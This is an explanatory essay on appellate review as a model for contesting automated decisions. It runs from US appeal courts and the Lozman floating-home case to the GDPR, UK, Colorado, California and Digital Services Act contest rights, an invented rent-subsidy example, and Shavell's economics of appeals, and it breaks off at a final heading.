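# Appellate review as a model for contesting automated decisions

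## How appellate review works

An appeal is a request for a different decision-maker, with the power to change the result, to review a decision. In the most familiar version, the party that loses a trial asks a higher court to review the judgment. Lawyers and software designers have begun to use the idea for decisions that software makes about people, such as whether a household qualifies for a benefit. How much of the idea applies to these decisions depends on what appeal courts do in practice, which is narrower than many people expect.

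In the United States, federal trials take place in 94 district courts. Above them are twelve regional courts of appeals and a thirteenth for specialised subjects such as patents, and above those is the Supreme Court. The loser at trial normally has a right to one appeal. According to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's official website, three randomly assigned judges read both sides' written arguments (briefs). They hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, and they decide more than 80 percent of appeals on the briefs alone. The appellant (the party appealing) must show that the trial court made a legal error that affected the outcome. The panel decides by majority vote. It can affirm the judgment, reverse it, or remand the case, which the Judicial Learning Center explains as sending it back for further action or a new trial. The panel usually gives its reasons in a written opinion.

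After the first appeal, which is the last for nearly everyone, the courts can decline to review a case again. The loser can ask all the judges of the court of appeals to rehear the case, or petition the Supreme Court. According to U.S. Courts' *Appeals*, the Supreme Court typically takes a case only when it involves an unusually important legal principle or when courts of appeals have interpreted the same law differently. In fiscal 2025 the regional courts of appeals received 41,824 filings, according to U.S. Courts. The Supreme Court received 3,856, some of them from state courts, and heard argument in 73, according to Wichita Liberty's *2025 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*.

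Other countries draw the line between trial and appeal less sharply. In many civil-law systems, which descend from the codes of continental Europe, the first appeal rehears the facts. A French court of appeal considers both facts and law and accepts new evidence, while the Cour de cassation above it reviews only questions of law. American appeals take less work because they defer to the first decision-maker's findings of fact, which is reasonable if those findings came from a trial.

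### One case through three courts

Fane Lozman lived in a floating home, a two-storey plywood structure with French doors and no engine or rudder. In 2006 a towing company moved it to a marina owned by the city of Riviera Beach, Florida, and Lozman soon clashed with the city over its plan to redevelop the marina. Judge Marcus (2011), in *City of Riviera Beach v. That Certain Unnamed Gray, Two-Story Vessel*, recounts that the city tried to evict Lozman, and that in 2007 a state jury found the attempt was retaliation for his protected speech. The city then adopted new marina rules, and in April 2009 it sued in federal court for unpaid dock fees and trespass. The suit named the home itself as defendant under admiralty law, which governs ships. A US marshal seized the home the same day and had it towed about eighty miles to Miami.

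Admiralty law applied only if the home was a "vessel", which a federal statute defines as any contrivance "used, or capable of being used, as a means of transportation on water". Lozman, who had no lawyer, said it was not a vessel. The district judge ruled that it was, held a two-day trial on how much Lozman owed, and issued written findings in January 2010. The judge found that Lozman owed $3,039.88 for dockage, based on the marina's ledger and the testimony of the city's forensic accountant, plus $1 for the trespass. The judge also ordered the sale of the home to pay the debt. Lozman asked the court of appeals for a stay, an order that would have halted the sale while he appealed. The court refused on March 3, 2010. The city bought the home the next day and later destroyed it.

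The appeal took until August 2011. Marcus, writing for the panel, applied two tests to the trial judge's work. The panel would disturb a finding of fact only if the evidence as a whole left it with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge had made a mistake. It owed the judge no deference on questions of law, including whether the home was a vessel, but the court's own earlier rulings bound it. Those rulings had held that a gutted salvage ship, a houseboat without an engine and a casino riverboat held to a dock by steel cables were all vessels. The test was whether the craft could still practically move, even if only under tow. The panel found that Lozman's home met this test and affirmed on every point.

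Lozman then petitioned the Supreme Court. According to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach, Florida*, he filed in November 2011, the Court agreed to hear the case three months later, and it reversed by seven votes to two in January 2013. Justice Breyer (2013), in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach, Florida*, explained that the Court had taken the case because courts of appeals disagreed about the word "capable". The Court usually looks for such a disagreement. Under its rule, which Ballotpedia's *Supreme Court Rule 10* reproduces, it rarely takes a case to correct a wrong finding of fact or the misapplication of a correctly stated rule. Breyer replaced the court of appeals' test with a narrower one. A structure is a vessel only if its build and its use would lead a reasonable observer to think that its design suits it, in practice, to transporting passengers or cargo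 by water. He found that nothing about Lozman's home, except that it floated, suggested such a design.

Breyer also noted that the city had posted a $25,000 bond before the sale, and took this to mean that Lozman could still recover money. Lozman recovered none. In August 2013, in *City of Riviera Beach v. That Certain Unnamed Gray, Two-Story Vessel* (2013), the same three Eleventh Circuit judges ordered the city's suit dismissed and declined to send the question of damages back to the trial court. Claims Journal (2014) reported that a judge had refused him any of the bond. He returned to the Supreme Court and asked it to make the city pay about $365,000 for the home and his legal fees, but WPTV's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects Riviera Beach floating home appeal by Fane Lozman* reports that the justices turned him down without comment. The Supreme Court's 2013 ruling did help other people. The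 Log's *U.S. Supreme Court rejects appeal for compensation for destruction of floating home* reports that it affected thousands of floating homes and business owners.

### What the parts are for

Four features of appellate review matter for anyone who wants to copy it: a record with reasons, a standard of review, precedent, and error correction.

The record is the material the first decision-maker had, and the reviewer checks the decision against it. Because the record holds the ledger, the accountant's testimony and the trial judge's statement of relying on both, three judges who did not hear the case can check the figure of $3,039.88. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to argue that having to give reasons disciplines officials even before anyone appeals, as well as making review possible. A closed record also pushes both sides to bring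 their evidence to the first hearing. That is hard on anyone who did not know what to bring, and an applicant who has only filled in a web form may never have had the chance to submit evidence.

A standard of review sets how much weight the reviewer gives the first decision. Under de novo review, for example, the reviewer gives it none, while under clear-error review the reviewer leaves a finding alone unless firmly convinced it is wrong. The purpose is to leave each question to whoever is better placed to answer it. The appeal judges defer to the trial judge on what Lozman owed because only the trial judge watched the accountant testify. The trial judge has no such advantage in reading a statute, and "vessel" should mean the same thing in Miami and Tampa, so the appeal judges review its meaning de novo.

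Precedent is an earlier ruling that later decision-makers must follow in similar cases. It makes outcomes consistent and extends corrections to people who never appealed, but it also spreads mistakes. For example, every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama, the states that the Eleventh Circuit covers, had to apply a test for what counts as a vessel until January 2013, when the Supreme Court found it too broad.

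Error correction is the power to change a wrong result and, ideally, to repair the harm. Lozman's case shows how much this depends on timing. The Supreme Court confirmed that his home was not a vessel, but only three years after the trial judge's final judgment. No one had paused the sale, so by then the home was gone and the reversal could correct only the law.

Correcting errors and setting precedent are mostly the work of different courts. Any losing party can bring a first appeal, which is largely for catching mistakes, while the Supreme Court chooses a few dozen cases a year to settle legal rules. A proposal to give people "something like an appeal court" could mean either correcting errors or setting precedent, which need quite different staffing.

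### Reconsideration, appeal and judicial review

Government agencies make far more decisions about most people's lives than courts do, and the ways of challenging those decisions have confusingly similar names. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) presents Australia's system for reviewing agency decisions as a template for challenging decisions by algorithms. The system's three routes differ in who reviews the decision, what they examine, and what powers they have.

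| Route | Who checks | What they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration ("internal merits review") | The agency that made the decision | Facts, law and policy | Replace the decision |
| Appeal to an outside body ("external merits review") | A tribunal | Facts, law and policy | Replace the decision |
| Judicial review | A court | Whether the decision process was lawful | Order the agency to decide again |

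Reconsideration is a fresh look at a decision by the same organisation, often without a fixed record or standard. It is quick and cheap and usually comes first, an order that Matthew, Guihot and Suzor (2018) also recommend for automated decisions in *Appeal Algorithmic Decisions*. The risk is that nothing changes between the original decision and the reconsideration. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a review by algorithm would simply produce the same decision, which it will if the same software runs on the same data and chance plays no part.

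Judicial review has a different weakness, which is that a person who wins may still be refused the visa or benefit. The court decides only whether the agency acted lawfully, and an agency that failed to give proper reasons may give them the second time and refuse again. In the United States, a petition for review of a federal agency's decision usually goes straight to a court of appeals, though disputes over Social Security may start in a district court. Either way, the person may already have been through the agency's own procedures, where most of the fact-finding happens.

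### Contestability, and why people reach for courts

Contestability is the ability of an affected person (the person a decision is about) to challenge the decision and get it changed if it is wrong. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with US officials, technology companies and advocates, defines it as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". Under this definition, a way to submit a challenge, such as an online complaint form, is not enough by itself.

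Design researchers often use "contestability" in a broader sense. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews the literature and identifies five features of contestable systems and six development practices. Requests for human review are one of the five features. The paper describes contestable AI as open to human intervention throughout its life, from design onwards. The sources it reviews differ widely. Hirsch and colleagues focus on the professionals who operate a system and can intervene before its prediction takes effect. Almada wants data and modelling choices to be open to dispute before launch as well. Sarra's requirements are the most demanding. For Sarra, contesting a decision means engaging with its substance, so the person needs a description of how it was made, a justification for it, and someone who will respond to them.

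Lyons and colleagues try to clarify the terms by using "contestability" for expert users who interact with a model and "contestation" for people who appeal its results. Few others have adopted this distinction, but it is useful in procurement because a vendor can truthfully call a product contestable if caseworkers can override it, even if a tenant whose application it refused cannot appeal.

Lyons and colleagues look to courts because officials also decide behind closed doors, and administrative law has had decades to work out how people affected by their decisions can object. Newer systems have often handled objections badly. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, of whom 230 had appealed a platform's decision and 245 had chosen not to. Those who appealed complained of missing instructions, getting no reply, and having no human to talk to. Some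 who didn't appeal had not known how or had expected no reply.

Drawing on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on procedural justice, Abiri argues that people will accept even decisions that go against them if they can question them, get an impartial second look within a known time, and receive an explanation and a remedy. But Abiri doubts that court-like procedure can solve every problem. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, writes reasoned opinions and aims to set precedent. This may make moderation less arbitrary, but it does not explain why a private company should hold such power over speech. A benefits office should also worry that an appeal route could leave applicants feeling well treated without correcting most of the wrong refusals.

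*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), a chapter on automated adjudication, makes the stronger claim that the state owes people an appeal. It argues that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, should have four core elements in all but trivial or routine cases: a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and an ability to appeal. It also argues that people should not be able to sell these rights. In its example, a state offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they agree that a machine-learning program may end their benefits with no appeal, and the chapter says courts should refuse to uphold the bargain. It considers and rejects the libertarian reply that the freedom to give up a right is itself a valuable right.

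The chapter's claim overstates current US law. It relies on *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court held that a school had to give suspended pupils notice, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to tell their side, but not an appeal. In *McKane v. Durston* (1894), the Court had held that due process does not require a state to offer an appeal even from a criminal conviction. But that ruling assumed that a full trial had come first. When software refuses an application and no official has seen it, the so-called appeal is the applicant's first chance to put the case to a person. The right to a hearing may be the better legal argument for such an appeal, because courts protect that right more strongly than the right to a second hearing. Some statutes already give people a right to contest automated decisions, whether or not a constitution requires it.

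### An invented rent-subsidy system

In this invented example, a city pays part of the rent of households whose income is 2,500 a month or less. Software reads each application, works out the income and issues the result with no official involved, so the result is an automated decision. (If an official decided after seeing the software's recommendation, it would be an AI-assisted decision.) The city is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. Each year the software refuses 4,000 applications. It is right in 3,400 cases and wrong in the other 600, or 15 percent, where the applicants qualified.

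One of the 600 goes to a woman whose true income is 2,400 a month. In the month the software checked, she also received a one-off payment of 500. The software counted it as regular monthly income, recorded 2,900, and refused her.

A 15 percent error rate is a realistic assumption. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* describes MIDAS, a Michigan program that accused more than 40,000 people of receiving benefits they were not due; 93 percent of the accusations later proved wrong. Australia's Robodebt system used flawed data and misreadings of the law to claw back benefits.

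The kind of review the woman needs depends on what went wrong. Two of the sources of error that Landau and colleagues list for such systems fit her case. The data about her may be wrong, if someone entered the 500 in the wrong field. Or the software may not reflect the city's rules, if its code treats every deposit as regular income. Reconsideration would fix the data error if a person looked at the payment, but would repeat the refusal if the city just ran the software again. An appeal body could find that her income is 2,400 and grant the subsidy. A court on judicial review might hold that the rules do not let the city count one-off payments, and order it to decide again.

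If the fault is in the code, she is not the only person affected. Landau and colleagues expect challenges to help, because a high rate of them can expose a flaw in the system. Lyons and colleagues are more doubtful. They argue that reviewing individual decisions may not reveal a systemic problem, and they would leave that to audits. Both can be right, depending on how many people appeal and whether anyone compares the results. This matters a good deal under a human-on-appeal design, in which software decides first and a person reviews only the decisions that people appeal. The city in the example does not know that 600 of its refusals are wrong, because it reviews only the ones that people appeal.

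## Which automated decisions people can already challenge

Anyone designing an appeal route should first find out which rights of review the affected people already have. The law may require a route, set its deadlines and specify who must run it. Which law applies depends on where the person lives, who made the decision, what it was about, and how large a part software played in it.

### The case for an individual right

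In 2021, most US proposals for regulating AI relied on audits and impact assessments of whole systems. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues that individuals should also have a right, modelled on due process, to contest decisions that AI makes about them. An audit might find that 15 percent of a benefits system's refusals are wrong, but it would not reverse any particular household's refusal. The proposed right would also cover decisions by private companies, to which the constitutional guarantee of due process does not normally apply. Kaminski and Urban acknowledge that it is unclear how much of the savings from automation would be spent on hearing challenges, and that reviewers who trust the machine too much may be biased against the people who challenge it.

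Kaminski and Urban compare existing procedures along two axes. The first runs from rules, which spell out each step, to standards, which set a goal and let whoever must comply choose the steps. The second runs from procedure alone to procedure backed by a substantive right, where the law also defines when the person should win.

The US Fair Credit Billing Act combines detailed rules with a substantive right. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must settle the matter within two billing cycles, and 90 days at most, and may not collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The act also lists what counts as a billing error. US copyright law has equally detailed steps for material on websites. A website takes material down when a copyright owner complains and restores it if the uploader objects and the owner does not sue, so the website never has to decide who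 is right. The EU's "right to be forgotten" is a substantive right with few fixed steps. It lets people have search engines drop inadequate or outdated results about them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest automated decisions, but it neither sets fixed steps nor defines a wrong decision.

The GDPR therefore leaves most of the design to the deployer, for whom the billing act is a more useful guide. A benefits office is well placed to copy the act because its decisions usually have a right answer. In the invented city, for example, a refusal is wrong if the household's income is 2,500 a month or less. An employer choosing between job applicants has no such test, so it can promise them little more than a fair procedure.

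### How large a part software must play

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. For decisions based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not apply to decisions authorised by law, though that law must contain its own safeguards. A city that pays benefits would normally rely on such a law, so applicants have to check that law to find out whether they can contest a refusal.

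A company might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made a related workaround harder. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it in deciding whether to lend.

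In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a contract could justify such a decision even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal kept the right to contest these decisions. Anyone designing a way for people in the EU to contest automated decisions would need to check whether the change has become law.

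The UK has moved further from prohibiting these decisions. Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed organisations to make solely automated decisions on almost any lawful ground, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. These safeguards apply whatever legal ground the organisation uses, so in this respect they protect a benefits applicant better than the EU's Article 22(3). They apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement".

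California's rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, have a similar trigger. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, explains that they apply when a business uses software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules don't cover decisions about public benefits or decisions by businesses below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. California's Senate Bill 947 would not help a benefits applicant either, because it concerns only the discipline and firing of workers.

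The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on the same day as California's rules and covers many more decisions. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The software only has to "materially influence" a consequential decision, meaning its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. The act therefore covers AI-assisted decisions as well as automated ones. Consequential decisions are those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, or essential government services and public benefits. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits.

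Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, users can complain about a platform's decision to remove a post, make a post harder to find, or suspend an account, whether software or a moderator made the decision. This is a practical advantage over the other laws, because users can rarely find out how a platform reached its decision.

### Proving that software mattered

Under the other laws, a deployer can answer a challenge by insisting that an employee made the decision, and the affected person usually has no evidence to the contrary. Colorado's attorney general, who had to write the detailed rules for the state's act, addressed this by presuming that the software mattered unless the deployer shows otherwise.

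The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page lists a first draft on August 11, 2026, an interim draft on October 6, and a public comment period that ended on October 26. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the final rules on November 19. It quotes Rule 6.2, under which an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the recruiter who made the decision, such as what other material they considered, how much time they had, and whether they had the power to depart from the software's result.

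Business groups and consumer advocates both objected to the October draft. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticised a version of the presumption that applied when the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argued that this version would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds, so it confused correlation with causation and gave employers less reason to use human reviewers. Kara Williams of EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility.

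Agreement between a person and a machine does not prove that the machine decided, as Crenshaw says, but the rule creates only a presumption, and only the deployer can know what its reviewer did. Under the October draft, a deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review of substantial information. This disadvantages deployers who review carefully but don't write anything down. If Staney's description is complete, the adopted presumption is broader than the October one because it applies whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software.

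### What each law gives the person

| Law | Trigger | Who may ask | Time limit | Who reviews | Power to reverse | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The person the decision is about | Response within one month, extendable to three | A person at the organisation | Person may contest; no test for when the result must change | Decisions that a law authorises, which need their own safeguards |
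| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Same effects, with no meaningful human involvement | The person the decision is about | None in these articles | A person at the organisation | Person may contest; no test for when the result must change | Special rules for sensitive data |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Software materially influences a consequential decision with an adverse outcome | Colorado residents and others seeking opportunities there | Notice within 30 days; none in the act for the review | A trained person the deployer designates | Reviewer must have authority to override | Review that is not "commercially reasonable"; many insurers and health-care organisations; fraud prevention |
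| California's rules | Business makes a significant decision without human involvement | California residents | 15 business days to stop using the software after an opt-out | A human reviewer, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Reviewer must have authority to overturn | Smaller businesses; some hiring and admissions tools |
| Digital Services Act, internal complaint | Any covered moderation decision | Users, and people who reported content | At least six months to complain | The platform, and not by software alone | Platform must reverse if the complaint is well founded | Micro and small platforms |
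| Digital Services Act, outside dispute body | Any covered moderation decision | Users, and people who reported content | Decision within 90 days, or 180 if highly complex | A certified independent body | Outcome does not bind the platform | Micro and small platforms |

Unlike the other laws, California's lets businesses choose between letting people opt out before the software decides and letting them appeal to a person afterwards. An opt-out spares people a wrong automated decision, but few will know in advance that they need it. An appeal comes after people have seen the result, when they have a reason to act.

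Colorado's act lets a person ask for instructions on correcting factually wrong personal data, and for "meaningful human review and reconsideration" of the decision. The correction right does not cover "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Human review is limited to what is commercially reasonable, which the act does not define. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* listed factors such as the size of the harm, whether it could be reversed, and the cost of the review. The draft put the burden of proof on the deployer, and presumed review to be reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. The department revised the draft before adopting the rules, so these details indicate its thinking, but the adopted text governs.

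A person who asks for a review in Colorado and never gets one cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation that the office thinks can be fixed. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026-27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With that budget, the state is unlikely to investigate many individual complaints.

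### Which appellate features the laws contain

All of these laws provide some way to change a wrong decision, but only the Digital Services Act expressly requires the reviewer to use it. Under that act, a platform must reverse its decision if a complaint gives sufficient grounds. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, with or without complaining to the platform first, but the platform doesn't have to accept that body's decision. Unlike an appeal court, neither the platform nor the dispute body is both independent and able to change the result. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the UK articles and Colorado's act all allow the deployer to appoint the reviewer, and none of them expressly requires the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker. In the terms set out earlier, these three laws create a right to reconsideration.

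Colorado's August draft came closer to an appeal. It called for an independent reviewer where feasible, a response within 45 days, and reasons specific to the person's evidence. It also called for the deployer to pause the adverse outcome during the review where possible. Lozman lost his home because no one paused the sale, and a tenant facing eviction because of a score is in a similar position. Pausing a refusal does less for a new applicant for a benefit, who still receives nothing during the review.

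The laws require little record-keeping. Colorado's reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence", which implies that someone has kept such evidence, and the act requires deployers to keep compliance records for three years. Article 22 itself does not require a record of the individual decision, although other GDPR articles give people access to their data. None of the laws limits review to the existing record, as an American appeal court would, so the person can submit new evidence.

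The duty to give reasons varies more. A platform must explain both its original decision and its answer to a complaint, and a Colorado deployer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person get an explanation from the deployer when a decision with significant effects rests on a system the act lists as high-risk, such as one for deciding eligibility for public benefits. It does not give the person a right to have the decision reviewed or changed. The EU has postponed the act's main duties for high-risk systems, and it is debatable whether this also delays Article 86, which is outside the chapter containing those duties but depends on that chapter's classification of systems as high-risk.

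None of the laws sets a standard of review. Colorado comes closest by requiring a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". That rules out automatic approval, but a reviewer could still give the software's result considerable weight. In the August draft, how much the reviewer had to check depended on the complaint. In one example, a shop refuses a customer a credit card because their credit score is below its threshold. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and need not look at the underlying evidence. In another, a landlord's software has misjudged a tenant who always paid on time. If the landlord cannot correct the software, the reviewer must assess the tenant's evidence de novo.

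No law in the table makes a successful challenge binding in later cases. Colorado's August draft comes closest, because in one of its examples the reviewer audits the software after a single complaint. If the audit finds a fault, the deployer can correct the software and rerun the decision for the person who complained, but the draft doesn't require it to rerun decisions about other people affected by the same fault. The dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act don't bind the platform even in the case before them.

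Courts that interpret these laws can still set precedent. The SCHUFA case began when one person was refused a loan, and the ruling changed what counts as an automated decision throughout the EU. This was possible because the GDPR lets complainants go to court. In Colorado, only the attorney general can sue under the act, so fewer cases will reach a judge, and the meaning of "commercially reasonable" may stay unsettled for years.

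### The refused applicant in Britain and Colorado

Suppose first that the invented city is in the UK. Its software refused the woman because it counted her one-off payment of 500 as regular income. No official took part, and losing a housing subsidy is a significant effect, so Article 22C applies. The city must tell her about the decision, let her explain the payment, and have a person review the decision if she asks. The article does not require the reviewer to reach a particular conclusion, but her true income is within the city's limit, so a reviewer who accepts her explanation has no basis for refusing her.

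If the city is in Colorado, she first has to show that the act covers it. The act defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado" and does not specify whether that includes a city. The list of covered decisions includes eligibility for public benefits, which suggests that the legislature wanted to cover at least some of the organisations that administer them. It would be easier to show that the act covers a private contractor that operated the software for the city.

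The city might also argue that its software only applies an income limit. The act exempts calculators, and the October draft, as Crenshaw describes it, allowed a deployer to rebut the presumption by showing that it consistently applied a hard cut-off. Crenshaw wanted the department to exclude threshold-based eligibility checks altogether. The woman's dispute shows a problem with that proposal, because she accepts the limit of 2,500 but objects to the figure of 2,900, which the software produced by classifying a payment as regular income. The department's August draft included a similar case, in which software judged a home buyer's income to be above a $75,000 limit for a grant. The organisation had to send a notice explaining the refusal, even though an employee had reviewed it.

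If the act does apply, her remedy depends on what went wrong. If someone entered the 500 in the wrong field, she can have the factual error corrected and the decision reconsidered. If the code treats every deposit as regular income, the payment data is accurate, so the correction right may not help her. In that case she needs human review, and her request should explain that the payment was a one-off. Otherwise, a reviewer following the credit-card example in the August draft might check that the software worked as designed, see 2,900 against a limit of 2,500, and confirm the refusal. Under that draft, she could wait 30 days for the notice and another 45 for an answer, or two and a half months without the rent subsidy.

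Suppose the city has an official look at each result before sending it out. In the UK, she loses her rights under Article 22C if the official's involvement was meaningful, even if the official made the same mistake as the software. In Colorado, the presumption still favours her because the official saw the software's output before deciding, so the city would have to show that the output did not materially influence the refusal.

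She may do better under ordinary benefits law, which applies whether or not a computer was involved. Colorado's act leaves existing rights in place. Federal rules for US housing vouchers, for example, entitle a refused applicant to an informal review by someone who neither made nor approved the decision and does not work under the person who did. The applicant can present objections and must receive a final decision with brief reasons. Those rules would not govern a city's own subsidy, but they require a more independent review than Colorado's act does. Housing agencies also already know how to run such reviews.

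## Reviewing every decision or only appealed ones

A refused voucher applicant gets an informal review only by asking for one. A city could also have an official check every refusal before sending it out. This would help people who never complain, but it would use up much of the money that automation saves. The better choice depends on who appeals and how often reviewers get the answer right, and most deployers don't know either of these things when they start.

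### Putting the person after the software

Organisations that want a person involved in an automated process usually have one approve each output. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes that a person review only the outputs that are appealed (human-on-appeal). The paper is mainly about medicine, where the appeal might come from a patient, a relative, a doctor or an insurer.

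Cohen and colleagues argue that specialists are expensive and scarce, but a few can supervise many decisions if only some people appeal. They add that involving a person in every decision can make the decisions worse, because people judge less consistently than algorithms and may let biased information sway them.

The affected person also knows facts that the software doesn't take into account. Software that ranks patients for a kidney may sensibly count the distance between donor and recipient, but Hawaii is so far from the mainland that a reviewer might make an exception for a patient there. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues", after Paul Meehl's example of a professor who has just broken a leg when a formula predicts that he will go to the movies. These facts are too rare for the formula to include, but they are decisive when they occur. Cohen and colleagues expect appeals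 to reveal them, which helps the appellant and may also show the developers that the software lacks an important variable.

Their remaining reasons concern trust and morality. In fertility treatment, software can rank embryos to help decide which one to implant. A young patient who can afford another cycle may be happy to accept the ranking, but an older patient, for whom a rejected embryo may mean never having a child, may want an embryologist to look again. An appeal gives that patient a say and leaves moral questions to a person in the cases that raise them.

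Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing designs like these. The argument about cost is hard to dispute as long as few people appeal. Most of the other arguments rely on the assumption that people who appeal generally have relevant information for the reviewer. Whether they do depends a good deal on the rules for bringing an appeal.

For those rules, Cohen and colleagues look to the courts again. A deployer that fears too many appeals could let reviewers choose which ones to hear, as the Supreme Court does. It could charge a flat fee, make the losing side pay, or penalise frivolous appeals. A deployer that fears only well-off people will appeal could provide free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, or even pay people who win. Cohen and colleagues would choose between these according to how well affected people can judge their own cases.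 The woman in the invented city can judge hers, since she knows that the 500 was a one-off payment. A patient whom software has ranked low for a kidney usually can't. (Cohen and colleagues also borrow standards of review and the grouping of similar cases, but neither helps if the mistakes never reach a reviewer.)

### Why wronged people should appeal more often

*The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argues on economic grounds that letting disappointed litigants appeal is often a cheaper way to reduce mistakes than spending more on every trial. Litigants have information about whether the court got their case wrong. Appealing takes time and money, so those who know they were wronged, and expect to win, are more willing to do it. The higher court then spends its effort on a small group of cases in which mistakes are unusually common.

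Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, adds that the threat of an appeal can improve the first decision. In the model, an adjudicator would like to depart from the correct result, and a litigant appeals if the departure costs them more than an appeal. If the correct award is 1,000 and an appeal costs each side 100, the adjudicator can choose anything from 900 to 1,100 without provoking one. Lowering the cost of appealing to 20 narrows the range to 980 to 1,020. In the simplest version, the adjudicator always stays inside the range, so no one appeals and the threat costs nothing. Random checks of decisions could have a similar effect, but someone has to carry them out. In another version, adjudicators cannot predict who will appeal, so people do appeal, and the process may cost more than it is worth.

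In another version, only one side can appeal, as when someone contests a Social Security award. Decisions in that person's favour then go unchecked. This is normal for benefits, where no one asks for a review of a subsidy they should not have received.

Schwartz (1995), in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, objected that Shavell's judges behave like automatons. If only wronged people appealed, a rational judge would reverse every appealed decision without reading the file, because the appeal itself would prove the mistake. People with no real grievance would notice and appeal too, and an appeal would no longer prove anything. Schwartz doubted that this cycle has a stable end point. He also saw no easy way to make unfounded appeals more expensive, since a court that could recognise them in advance would not need to hear them. Finally, he criticised Shavell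 for letting people choose whether to appeal while taking the cases that reach trial as given, which makes better trials look less worthwhile than they might be.

Shavell's 1995 article anticipated the problem and proposed that the rules of procedure forbid judges to infer anything from the fact that someone appealed. Schwartz replied that a judge hearing an appeal would have no reason to obey such a rule. In *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996), Shavell maintained the assumption that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial. Chopard, Marion and Roussey agree with Shavell on this point in *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (2014), because appeal courts in practice reconsider the case.

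Shavell seems to be right about courts, where judges have to give reasons. The risk is greater in a benefits office, where a reviewer who has forty appeals to finish by Friday and knows that most appeals succeed may well start granting them unread. The office can make Shavell's assumption more realistic by requiring the reviewer to name the document that settles each case, such as a payslip. Even then, it should not expect only people with good cases to appeal, since about three quarters of appeals in American courts fail (Shavell, 2009, *On the Design of the Appeals Process*).

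Chopard and colleagues disagree with Shavell about how appeals affect the first decision-maker. A judge who hates being reversed will take more care if the losing party can appeal, but one who mainly wants the final result to be right may take less, because the higher court will fix some of the mistakes. In their model, the judge's loss is αh from a mistake that stands, where h is the harm to society and α is how much the judge minds it, and z from a mistake that is reversed, which is embarrassing. If the higher court reverses a share q of mistakes, the expected loss from making one changes from αh to (1 − q)αh + qz, which is lower whenever z is smaller than αh. With αh at 10, z at 2 and half of all mistakes reversed, it falls from 10 to 6. The model describes criminal trials, where the effect on crime complicates the result, and it proves only that appeals can reduce care, since no one has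 measured how often they do.

The people who buy, test and configure software can become careless. A city that expects appeals to catch mistakes may test its software less thoroughly before launch. If losing an appeal only means paying a subsidy the city already owed, the city faces almost no penalty for the error. It also saves money when someone it wrongly refuses doesn't appeal.

### The arithmetic in the invented city

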